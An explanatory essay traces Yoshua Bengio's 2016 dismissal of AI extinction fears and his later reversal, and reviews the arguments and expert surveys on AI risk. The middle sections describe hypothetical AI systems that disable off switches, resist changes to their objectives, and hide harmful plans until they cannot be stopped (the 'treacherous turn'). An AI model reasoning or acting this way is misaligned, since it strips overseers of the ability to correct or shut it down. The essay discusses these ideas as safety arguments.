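# Yoshua Bengio's 2016 dismissal of AI extinction fears and later reversal

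## What did Bengio say in 2016, and how have the claims held up?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. In January 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress of AI, and that a takeover by computers was not what worried him most. He changed his mind in 2023, and since then few scientists have warned more prominently that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. The reversal drew attention because of his standing. He founded the Montreal research institute Mila and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning. The host of the ACM ByteCast podcast introduced him as the most cited scientist in computer science.

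Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on data. A neural network is a web of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and each connection between units has a number that sets its strength. Bengio explained the training in Scientific American (2016). The network makes a guess about an example, such as a photograph, and an algorithm then shifts the numbers very slightly towards values that give better guesses. After perhaps millions of examples, the network can recognise things that were not among them. In a network for faces, the early layers respond to simple shapes, later ones to eyes and mouths, and the last layer gives a name, all without a programmer writing down what a face looks like.

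Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

### The warnings and the interview

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and famous people outside AI research began to sound alarmed. In August of that year, the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book in a tweet, reprinted by Transcend, that called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking thought that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a quote the World Science Festival later used to open a panel. Bill Gates expressed milder concern in January 2015. In remarks quoted in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial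 Intelligence Courses* (2017), he expected machines to do many jobs for people first and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later.

Many people who built AI systems were unimpressed. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Korbonits, 2015) notes that Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google before moving to the Chinese company Baidu, called fears of "evil killer robots" overblown. Will Knight, the magazine's senior editor for AI and robotics, took this argument to Bengio. The magazine published Bengio's answers to seven questions on 29 January in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016).

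Readers often confuse who said what on that page. The magazine wrote the headline and, in the line beneath it, accused worried people of "misunderstanding the state of computer science". Knight used "overblown" to describe how the direst statements sounded to many developers. Bengio used neither phrase. The interview also ran in the March/April print issue, where Kaspars (2016) found it. He recommended it to readers in *AI is Overrated*, a title that goes further than anything Bengio said.

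### Progress, and the missing recipe

Knight first asked whether people should worry about how fast AI was advancing. Bengio replied that some people were "grossly overestimating" how far the field had come. He said the results looked magical but came from many years of small progress, "including mundane things like more data and computer power". He also said people underestimated how much science remained to be done.

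That was a fair description in January 2016. A researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* described a test of multiple-choice science questions on which no system scored above 60 percent. The best systems relied partly on searching texts for words that appear together, such as "electricity" and "iron".

It is less clear who the charge of overestimating applied to, because Bengio named nobody and the people most worried about extinction were generally not the ones who predicted the earliest dates for human-level AI. Scott Alexander pointed this out in May 2015, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. AI researchers surveyed in 2014 had on average given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and Bostrom had said he expected it significantly later. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was more optimistic and expected it in the mid-2020s.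 *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) places Legg at the optimistic end of a very broad range and Ng at the other.

Legg's date looks much more plausible now than it did in 2016. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Someone who thinks that forecast is far too aggressive could still conclude that underestimating the coming decade's progress was a more serious mistake in 2016 than overestimating it.

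Bengio's aside about mundane things has held up best. In his Scientific American article that June, he expanded on it by naming two crucial factors in the success of deep learning: graphics chips designed for video games, which brought an immediate tenfold increase in computing speed, and huge sets of labelled data. Much of the later progress came from larger networks, more text and more chips, though new science, including better network designs, also contributed. Companies are spending as if they believe this approach will keep working. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026). But Bengio's point about mundane things is in tension with the other half of the same answer, because if data and computing power can produce so much of the progress, the amount of science still to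 do is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

Knight then borrowed Musk's image and asked whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon". Bengio answered that nobody had suddenly found "some magical recipe". He said that journalists liked the story of a lone inventor in a garage, and that companies liked to announce that AI was almost here and that they would deliver it.

Bengio's claim about a secret recipe in a garage has held up. Such a recipe would presumably give its owner a long lead, and nobody has a long lead. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with freely downloadable weights trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Bengio's remark about companies has held up less well, since several of them went on to build roughly what their publicity had promised.

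### Self-improvement

Knight then raised the idea that AI could start improving itself and become difficult to control. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

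"It's not how AI is built these days," Bengio replied. He described machine learning as a slow, painstaking process of acquiring information from millions of examples. A machine did improve itself, he said, but "very, very slowly" and only in specialised ways, and the algorithms were nothing like little viruses that program themselves.

All of this was true, but it doesn't quite answer Good's argument. Bengio was describing a network that gets better at its task as training adjusts its numbers, while Good had in mind a machine that does an engineer's job. A network could learn as slowly as Bengio said and still, once trained, write the code and plan the experiments for its successor. No system in 2016 could do anything like this, so the difference hardly mattered in practice, and Bengio saw no reason to revise his answer for some time. In 2018 he told the author Martin Ford that such scenarios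 were "not compatible with how we build AI right now", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*.

As of late 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is a single estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Other evidence points the other way. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts.

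Bengio's sentence is perhaps half out of date. Training still consists of small adjustments over vast numbers of examples, and today's models are not self-programming viruses. But AI now does some of the work of building AI, which is the part of Good's argument that Bengio did not address in the interview.

### Learning without labels, and understanding language

When Knight asked for the big unsolved problems, Bengio put unsupervised learning first, meaning learning from data that no human has labelled. Most successful systems at the time used supervised learning, in which a person supplies the right answer with every example, such as the caption "sunset" with a picture of a sunset. For self-driving cars, people were marking the pedestrians and roads in huge numbers of images. Bengio said that neither humans nor animals learn like that, and added, "We're missing something big." His laboratory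 was working on unsupervised learning, though he thought it would probably not help anyone "build a product tomorrow".

The diagnosis was excellent. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next word or word fragment in enormous quantities of text. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Researchers usually call this self-supervised learning, and the chatbot industry depends on it.

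In the June 2016 article, Bengio described networks that predict the next word of a sentence, and noted that the same ability lets them generate new text one word at a time. He gave this about a sentence before moving on to translation. In hindsight, he was oddly close to what would supply much of what AI then lacked, though it would have taken unusual foresight to see that predicting the next word could do this at a large enough scale.

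Training still involves human help, since companies pay people to write and grade answers at later stages. Models also still struggle with images, the area from which Bengio drew his own example. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy and traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

The same exam is relevant to natural language understanding, the other unsolved problem Bengio named. His test for it was whether someone could take a paragraph, "ask any question about it", and get a reasonable answer of the sort a human would give. "We are still far from that," he added.

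Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, which should make it hard for models. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. The exam differs from Bengio's test because it has a fixed list of questions, many of which involve pictures. Still, the best models pass on the ordinary reading of Bengio's phrase "basically answer in a reasonable way", though someone who reads "any question" strictly can point to the 86%. Bengio conceded the larger point some time ago in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, where he called the mastery of language that he saw after the release of ChatGPT "completely unexpected".

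He also thought that true machine intelligence would require combining deep learning with older work on reasoning and logic, and that his colleagues should pay more attention to neuroscience. Reasoning did turn out to matter. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems, and a note by Vassilevska Williams credits an internal model at the AI company Anthropic with producing the proof. However, the combination took a form that Bengio's answer doesn't really suggest. Developers mostly trained language models to write out long chains of reasoning, and did not add a separate logic engine. Neuroscience seems to have played a smaller part than he hoped.

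### The nearer worries

In 2016, Bengio was more worried about the misuse of AI than about computers taking over the world, "in a foreseeable future". He listed bad military uses, the manipulation of people "through really smart advertising", and the loss of many jobs. He said society needed a collective response and should not leave matters to "the law of the jungle".

People are now misusing AI, although the clearest case was not on the list. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, which are systems that take actions to achieve a goal as well as answer questions (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The agency judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought that good security practice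 would stop nearly all of those it had seen.

The evidence on jobs is weaker than his phrase "many people" suggests. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but chatbots may not have caused it. The collective response to military AI seems to be at an early stage. The US Treasury Secretary said after a summit in November 2026 that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

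### What Bengio left open

Bengio did not call superintelligence impossible in the interview, or put a date on it. His most dismissive remarks were about the public mood. He said AI had been so disappointing for years that "artificial stupidity" would have been a better name, and that people were now frightened because they saw impressive demonstrations and connected them with science fiction. When Knight pressed him on whether it was still important to think now about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio said "Absolutely" and added, "We ought to be talking about these things."

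Bengio had already endorsed that view in January 2015, when he signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Hawking and Musk signed it too. The letter was four paragraphs long, with twelve pages of research priorities attached. The signatories expected great benefits from AI and called for research on how to avoid its pitfalls, including systems that people could not control. The letter was mild enough for both sceptics and those worried about AI to sign with little discomfort. That spring, Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarised the common ground as agreement that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good.

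The same month, Bengio answered questions for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). The reporter was openly scornful of the worriers, and one researcher in the piece thought the field would be "baffled" to build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse any time soon. But the reporter wrote that Bengio had responded to Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons by speaking about the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown". Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and a fellow pioneer of deep learning, took a similar message from Bengio. Slate Star Codex quotes LeCun as saying that people should think about even a very unlikely AI uprising and design precautions, but that, "as Yoshua [Bengio] wrote, we have quite a bit of time".

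Bengio may have shifted somewhat between that article and Knight's interview. V_V (2016), in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, posted extracts from the interview on the forum LessWrong and counted Bengio among the researchers sceptical of *imminent* extinction. David Krueger, a PhD student in Bengio's laboratory, replied that the interview was significant progress compared with the Popular Science piece. Krueger had talked with Bengio about the subject several times and reported that "he has moved on this issue". Another reader thought Bengio had dealt thoroughly with imminent extinction but had not addressed the possibility of later extinction.

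## What was the case for extinction risk in 2016, and did Bengio answer it?

The people most worried about extinction in 2016 had an argument that did not depend on when superintelligence would arrive. Several writers contributed parts of it over half a century. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. People will eventually build AI that far exceeds them, and the last stretch could be fast, because AI systems will do the work of improving AI.
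2. A highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal.
3. Almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to keep running, to protect that goal and to gain resources.
4. The goals that people specify will tend to leave out things that people care about.
5. A system with a wrong goal may behave well until it is too strong for anyone to stop.

If all five hold, people could permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and it could wipe out humanity as a threat to its plans or a source of useful material. This could happen even if the machine had no malice or consciousness.

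### Where the premises come from

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion to lead either to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and he thought it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In his better-known 1965 paper, he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Gizmodo quotes that condition, but Slate Star Codex ends its quotation just before it.

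*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarises Nick Bostrom's model of the intelligence explosion, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If AI supplies the effort in proportion to its own intelligence, growth is exponential when the difficulty stays constant and linear when the difficulty rises in step with intelligence. So a lot depends on the difficulty, which nobody knew how to measure.

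There were good objections to the fast version of the case. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, so there is "no one place to improve it" and no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The short gaps between today's leading models support his argument. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, rejected the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, in which researchers pile up "a kind of Smartonium". But these objections mostly concern a sudden takeover by one machine, and people could also lose control gradually to many systems.

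The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence can go with almost any goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could use that skill to cure diseases or to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom argued that even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is only that such machines are possible, not that bad goals are likely, but it means that a sufficiently clever machine wouldn't necessarily be wise.

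Instrumental convergence, the claim about self-preservation and resources, goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Eleven days before Bengio's interview appeared, Omohundro (2016) restated it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, using the example of a chess machine. A machine whose goal is to play good chess has reason to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. It also has reason to get more resources, copy itself, improve its algorithms and resist any change to its goal. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that members of his audiences had stood up and screamed at him.

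The nephew was right about the logic, but it has limits. Omohundro made an exception for perverse goals, such as turning oneself off. Bostrom added that an agent might not find expansion worthwhile if it faced rivals of similar power or lacked easy ways to gather resources. The premise therefore matters most for very capable systems and has little bearing on a household robot.

Stuart Russell (2014), a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, explained in *Of myths and moonshine* why the goal would probably be wrong. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If a delivery car's objective includes only travel time, pedestrian safety is one of the remaining variables, and the car will sacrifice any amount of it to save a second. Russell compared this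 with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the 2014 book, Bostrom argued that an AI could pass safety tests and still be dangerous. He imagined decades in which driverless cars crash less and military robots hit fewer civilians as AI gets smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general system, see it behave well in a sealed test environment, and let it out. In Bostrom's example, the AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does this best by being helpful and making money. Once it is clever enough, it can do better by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, and it has reason to hide this idea until nobody can interfere. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn".

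This premise is the hardest to test, because a weak system would probably behave well whether the premise is true or false. A record of good behaviour would therefore be little evidence of either safety or danger.

### The coffee robot

Russell's favourite illustration is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. He wrote in Scientific American that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere.

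Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody has programmed it to value survival. It would do the same if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

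Yann LeCun and Russell argued about this on Facebook in 2019, in a thread that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. LeCun thought that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without "some safeguard terms", which he compared to building cars without brakes. In the example, the safeguard is a penalty *p* for disabling the switch. Disabling the switch is then worth 1 − *p* and leaving it alone is worth 0.95, so with any penalty above 0.05, leaving it alone is worth more.

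A penalty for disabling the off switch solves the problem only for that one action. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who was arguing on LeCun's side, said an all-powerful robot would have no need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around the switch. Russell answered that a robot that nobody can ever switch off is one of the things to avoid. A force field would also leave the switch working, so the penalty might never apply. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective. Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and installing it in the machine.

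LeCun agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, and concluded that people must be able to update a machine's objective. Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks when the bad effects emerged. Russell thought this supported his own argument, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

Both were right about Facebook. The important disagreement is whether people could still correct a system far more capable than they are. If a robot expects to deliver less coffee under a new objective, it has the same reason to resist that objective as it has to stop people from switching it off. LeCun expected machines to be easier to control than people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. That is an advantage only while the machine cannot prevent them from doing so.

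LeCun had a better reply, that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom had considered a similar case, an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. It might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. But Bostrom noted that this happens only if the extra checking has no relevant downside for the agent, so a small penalty for effort would probably stop it.

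Russell's remedy was to make the robot uncertain about what people want. In the slides of Russell (2019), the robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its plan is worth 1 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −5. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, for an expected value of 0.9. Letting the person decide is therefore worth 0.5 more than acting at once. This gain depends on the person judging correctly, and it disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good.

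### What Bengio answered

In the interview, Bengio discussed how soon very capable systems might come and how quickly a learning system can improve itself. He did not address what a capable system with a wrong goal would do, though Knight never asked him about it. The closest question was about unleashing a demon, which Bengio took as a question about sudden breakthroughs. He was more worried about people misusing AI, but preventing that would not stop a machine from pursuing the wrong goal for a well-meaning owner.

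Bengio had offered a more direct argument against superintelligence a year earlier, in answers to Popular Science that Brundage quotes. He suggested that AI research might one day face "a kind of wall", because the complexity of the problems grows exponentially. Human intelligence might face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Computers might then become as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge, and get no further. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, the difficulty would grow faster than the effort. Bengio called this no more than an informed guess. In a later blog post titled *Superintelligence*, he still thought it far from certain that anyone could build AI "wildly more intelligent than us".

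However, the wall would prevent the danger only if AI hit it before becoming dangerous. Brundage lists advantages that Bostrom expected digital minds to have even without deeper insight, including easy copying and expandable memory. A million copies of a very good engineer might be hard to control even if no single copy was superintelligent.

Manfred, the LessWrong reader who had found nothing in the interview about later extinction, commented under V_V's post that members of the media had, Manfred suspected, got their idea of the worry from brief celebrity statements. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, thought it unproductive to assign researchers like Bengio to a side. In 2015, Brundage had complained about articles that tried to debunk the worriers by listing the limitations of current AI. The worriers already accepted those limitations, and thought the safety problem was hard enough to justify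 starting work on it decades early.

### What other experts thought

Later in 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to settle the matter by polling fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He asked them only when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. Of those who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", about 25% thought it would never happen, and 7.5% expected it within 25 years. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

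In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone in his poll about a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll. They argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They quoted Bostrom's statement that it was "no part of the argument" in his book that a big breakthrough was near. Etzioni replied that "time will tell", and apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni did not oppose all safety research, since Korbonits lists him among the signatories of the 2015 open letter that Bengio signed.

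Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, since a date is not an estimate of risk. Their own evidence was somewhat less striking than they made it sound. They pointed to a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. That figure combines ordinary bad outcomes with catastrophes. On average, respondents gave an existential catastrophe alone an 8% chance.

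In a larger 2016 survey about both dates and dangers, Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied. On average they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. For machines taking over every occupation, which means nearly the same thing, the date was 2139. They also expected AI to take nearly fifty years to do original high-level mathematical research, and it took about ten. Expert dates were therefore a weak basis for anyone's confidence, including Etzioni's. When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the 2062 date had moved earlier, to 2047.

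The typical respondent in 2016 gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 70% thought that Russell's argument identified a problem of at least moderate importance. Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times that most AI researchers discounted an intelligence explosion, but this was only roughly true of the respondents. Half gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at most a 40% chance of being broadly correct, and 29% gave it more than 60%.

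### Was it too early to work on?

The same researchers were much less convinced of the need to act at once. About 63% rated work on Russell's problem as less valuable, at that time, than work on other problems in the field. LeCun later gave the best reason for this view. He said in the 2019 thread that until there was at least "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous, intelligent machine, people were arguing about "the sex of angels". Safeguards are easier to design for a machine whose design is already known.

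Russell replied that we can see that a fixed, wrong objective is dangerous without knowing how a future system will achieve it. His answer justifies thinking about the problem, but it doesn't show that the solutions of 2016 would fit later machines. Much of the early theory concerned agents with an explicit objective, like the coffee robot. Language models gained most of their knowledge by predicting text, and nobody wrote down a list of their goals. Some of the early work was bound to fit them badly, and LeCun deserves credit on that point.

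The two camps disagreed less about what to do than their quarrel suggested. Scott Alexander joked in 2015 that sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, without any panic or bans. He thought the serious disagreement was about whether AI would improve so abruptly that the safety work had to be finished beforehand. Even the worried researchers on his list differed about this. David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago, considered human-level AI potentially very dangerous but expected its early stages to be safe and to provide "an excellent test bed" for safety methods. If he was right, waiting for a real design would do little harm, but if Bostrom was right about the treacherous turn, the results from that test bed could be excellent and still misleading.

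## When and why did Bengio change position?

Bengio had accepted much of the case for extinction risk by 2019, but he did not change his research in response until 2023. In the meantime he drastically shortened his estimate of how far off human-level AI was. He also became willing to act on an argument he had understood for years.

### Before ChatGPT

A year after the 2016 interview, Bengio went to a conference on beneficial AI and signed the Asilomar Principles, a list of guidelines the conference produced. Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, asked whether he had been thinking less about AI safety beforehand, and he answered "True". One principle held that designers should be able to assure that a highly autonomous system shares human values. Bengio thought "assured" was too strong and would have preferred "we'll do our best". He said that much of what people value is innate and that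 machine learning may not be able to pick it up.

So he already doubted that anyone could align an AI perfectly, but this doesn't seem to have alarmed him. In 2018 Martin Ford interviewed him for *Architects of Intelligence* and asked about Musk's and Hawking's warnings. Bengio replied, "I'm not concerned about these things", and called the scenarios "science fiction as far as I'm concerned", though he allowed that things might be different in a few decades. He also thought the fears might distract people from killer robots and biased data. Ford let his interviewees revise their transcripts, so this was probably not a slip of the tongue.

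Bengio also refused to give Ford a date for human-level AI, "because we have no clue", saying only that it would not come in the next few years. He borrowed LeCun's image of researchers who climb a hill, see more hills behind it, and cannot tell how many are left.

In these years he worried mostly about what people would do with AI. In November 2018, Mila's *Yoshua Bengio, one of the fathers of AI is worried* announced another interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he objected to killer robots and to the concentration of power in a few companies. Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried* reprints those answers. In January 2019 he told Nature that the "dangers of abuse" were very real (Common Dreams, 2019). That June, when asked for the biggest risk in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI* (Takahashi, 2019), he named the threat to democracy. On the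 timing of human-level AI, he said, "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years."

In the same year, Bengio read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of AI. He later wrote that he had understood Russell's arguments "intellectually" but had not digested what they meant for him and his career. At the time, he still believed that AI research was on a good course and that existential dangers were far off.

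He had certainly understood them. In the 2019 Facebook thread about the coffee robot, it was Bengio who pressed LeCun to respond to Russell. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* contains several of his concessions:

- It was "not clear" that people could solve misalignment, though it seemed reasonable to expect that they would in future.
- An AI cleverer than people might foil their attempts to give it harmless objectives. He found it hard to deny this possibility completely.
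- As agents gain power, they can exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more damage by it, which leaves little time or warning to react.
- Even with a solution to misalignment, a single careless or greedy person could release a dangerous AI.

He also found a weakness in one of LeCun's safeguards. LeCun suggested building equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives of the first ones. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which judges whether images made by the network's other part, the generator, look real. Bengio replied that learned judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a judge that never changes ends up making only one kind of thing. This implies that a powerful system might meet the objectives another AI sets for it without doing what people want.

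Bengio's reasoning was therefore close to Russell's, but he was closer to LeCun on urgency, since he thought such machines were "not for tomorrow". He said that he and LeCun both wanted to distance the subject from "terminator scenarios". He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing misalignment, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

Bengio's last statement before ChatGPT was the essay *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*. It is undated, but it responds to a newspaper article of 23 January 2022, so he presumably wrote it early that year. He was confident that people would be able to build AI smarter than themselves, but he was scathing about anyone who claimed to know when, and asked why they did not announce the exact date "in the manner of Nostradamus". He listed the dangers as killer drones, discrimination, and people misusing AI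 for power, money or revenge. He wanted immediate regulation because nobody knew how fast the technology would advance.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found questions it answered incoherently. Within a month or two he was more and more impressed. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* calls his reaction "visceral", which sounds more sudden, but also says he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

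GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and Bengio saw clear progress in System 2 abilities, the slow and deliberate reasoning that he had long thought deep learning lacked. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. The gap now seemed smaller to him than it had before, and he thought a training method he had been working on for over two years might close the rest of it.

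On 29 March he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). He explained why in a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, which Matuschak (2023) dates to 5 April in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*. Bengio wrote that there was "an unexpected acceleration" and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

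This post is valuable because he wrote it while his position was changing. It focuses less on extinction than on what malicious or careless people could do with these tools, which he called "very dangerous" and likely. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He mentioned AI systems that turn out harmful despite their programmers' intentions, but as a longer-term risk that was hard to predict. He also disagreed with much of what others had written about existential risk, and wanted people to discount distant dangers because they were uncertain.

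About eight weeks later he signed a second statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority". Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, reported it in Fortune on 31 May. Bengio's later account suggests that in between he had started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. If he remembers the order correctly, the surprise about capabilities came first, then worry about misuse, then fear of losing control.

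The same Fortune article quotes him as telling the BBC, "You could say I feel lost." A BBC headline had also described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work. In August, Bengio denied ever saying this to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers on the idea of doing good. Pringle also prints a version of that sentence, just before the disputed one. Only a full recording could show who is right, but the dispute is about one word, and Bengio described his distress at much greater length in August.

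### The explanation of August 2023

Bengio published that account on 12 August 2023. The most striking change was in his forecast for human-level AI, which he had thought was "decades to centuries away" and now expected in 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), "with 90% confidence". He didn't show how he arrived at the numbers, and he had mocked dated predictions only about a year and a half before. His new forecast is probably best read as a considered guess by someone who had just been badly surprised.

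He then argued that human-level AI would not stay at human level for long, and credited the point to a talk by Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him and LeCun. People pass on knowledge slowly, since speech carries about 39 bits a second. Someone reading out the billion 16-bit connection strengths of a fairly small network would need 13 years without a break, but a link carrying ten billion bits a second would copy them in under two seconds. Many copies of a system can therefore learn in parallel and share the results.

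The comparison is somewhat exaggerated, because a spoken sentence can convey a lot to a listener who already knows the subject. It also shows only that machines could share knowledge quickly, and they would still have to discover it. But it is a good reply to Bengio's 2015 suggestion that AI might stop advancing near human intelligence. Even if no single machine could get past that level, many machines sharing everything they knew might still outdo any group of people.

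He also grew more worried about misuse. Anyone with access to a seemingly harmless model could adapt it for malicious purposes by changing its instructions or by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on new examples. This took very little data and almost no money. People could also turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet, as the program AutoGPT had shown that spring. LeCun's 2019 point that essentially no AI system was autonomous had become less reassuring, because by 2023 hobbyists were adding crude autonomy themselves.

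Finally, he wrote about a grandchild, then 20 months old, and about how painful it is to think that one's work may be destructive. He wrote that people prefer reassuring arguments and admitted to "somehow looking the other way" in the past.

Bengio did not say that catastrophe was certain, and he criticised people who did. He compared the dispute to one between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio wanted scientists to be careful about what they claim, but wanted decision-makers to behave like Szilard. He had noticed the same disagreement between LeCun and Russell in 2019, and had now taken Russell's side.

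### The harsher account of October 2026

Three years later, Bengio criticized himself much more harshly in an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). He wrote that he had "minimized the arguments of some" of his colleagues because he could not bear to think that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning, believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. He wrote that the cognitive dissonance "became too much" when ChatGPT came out.

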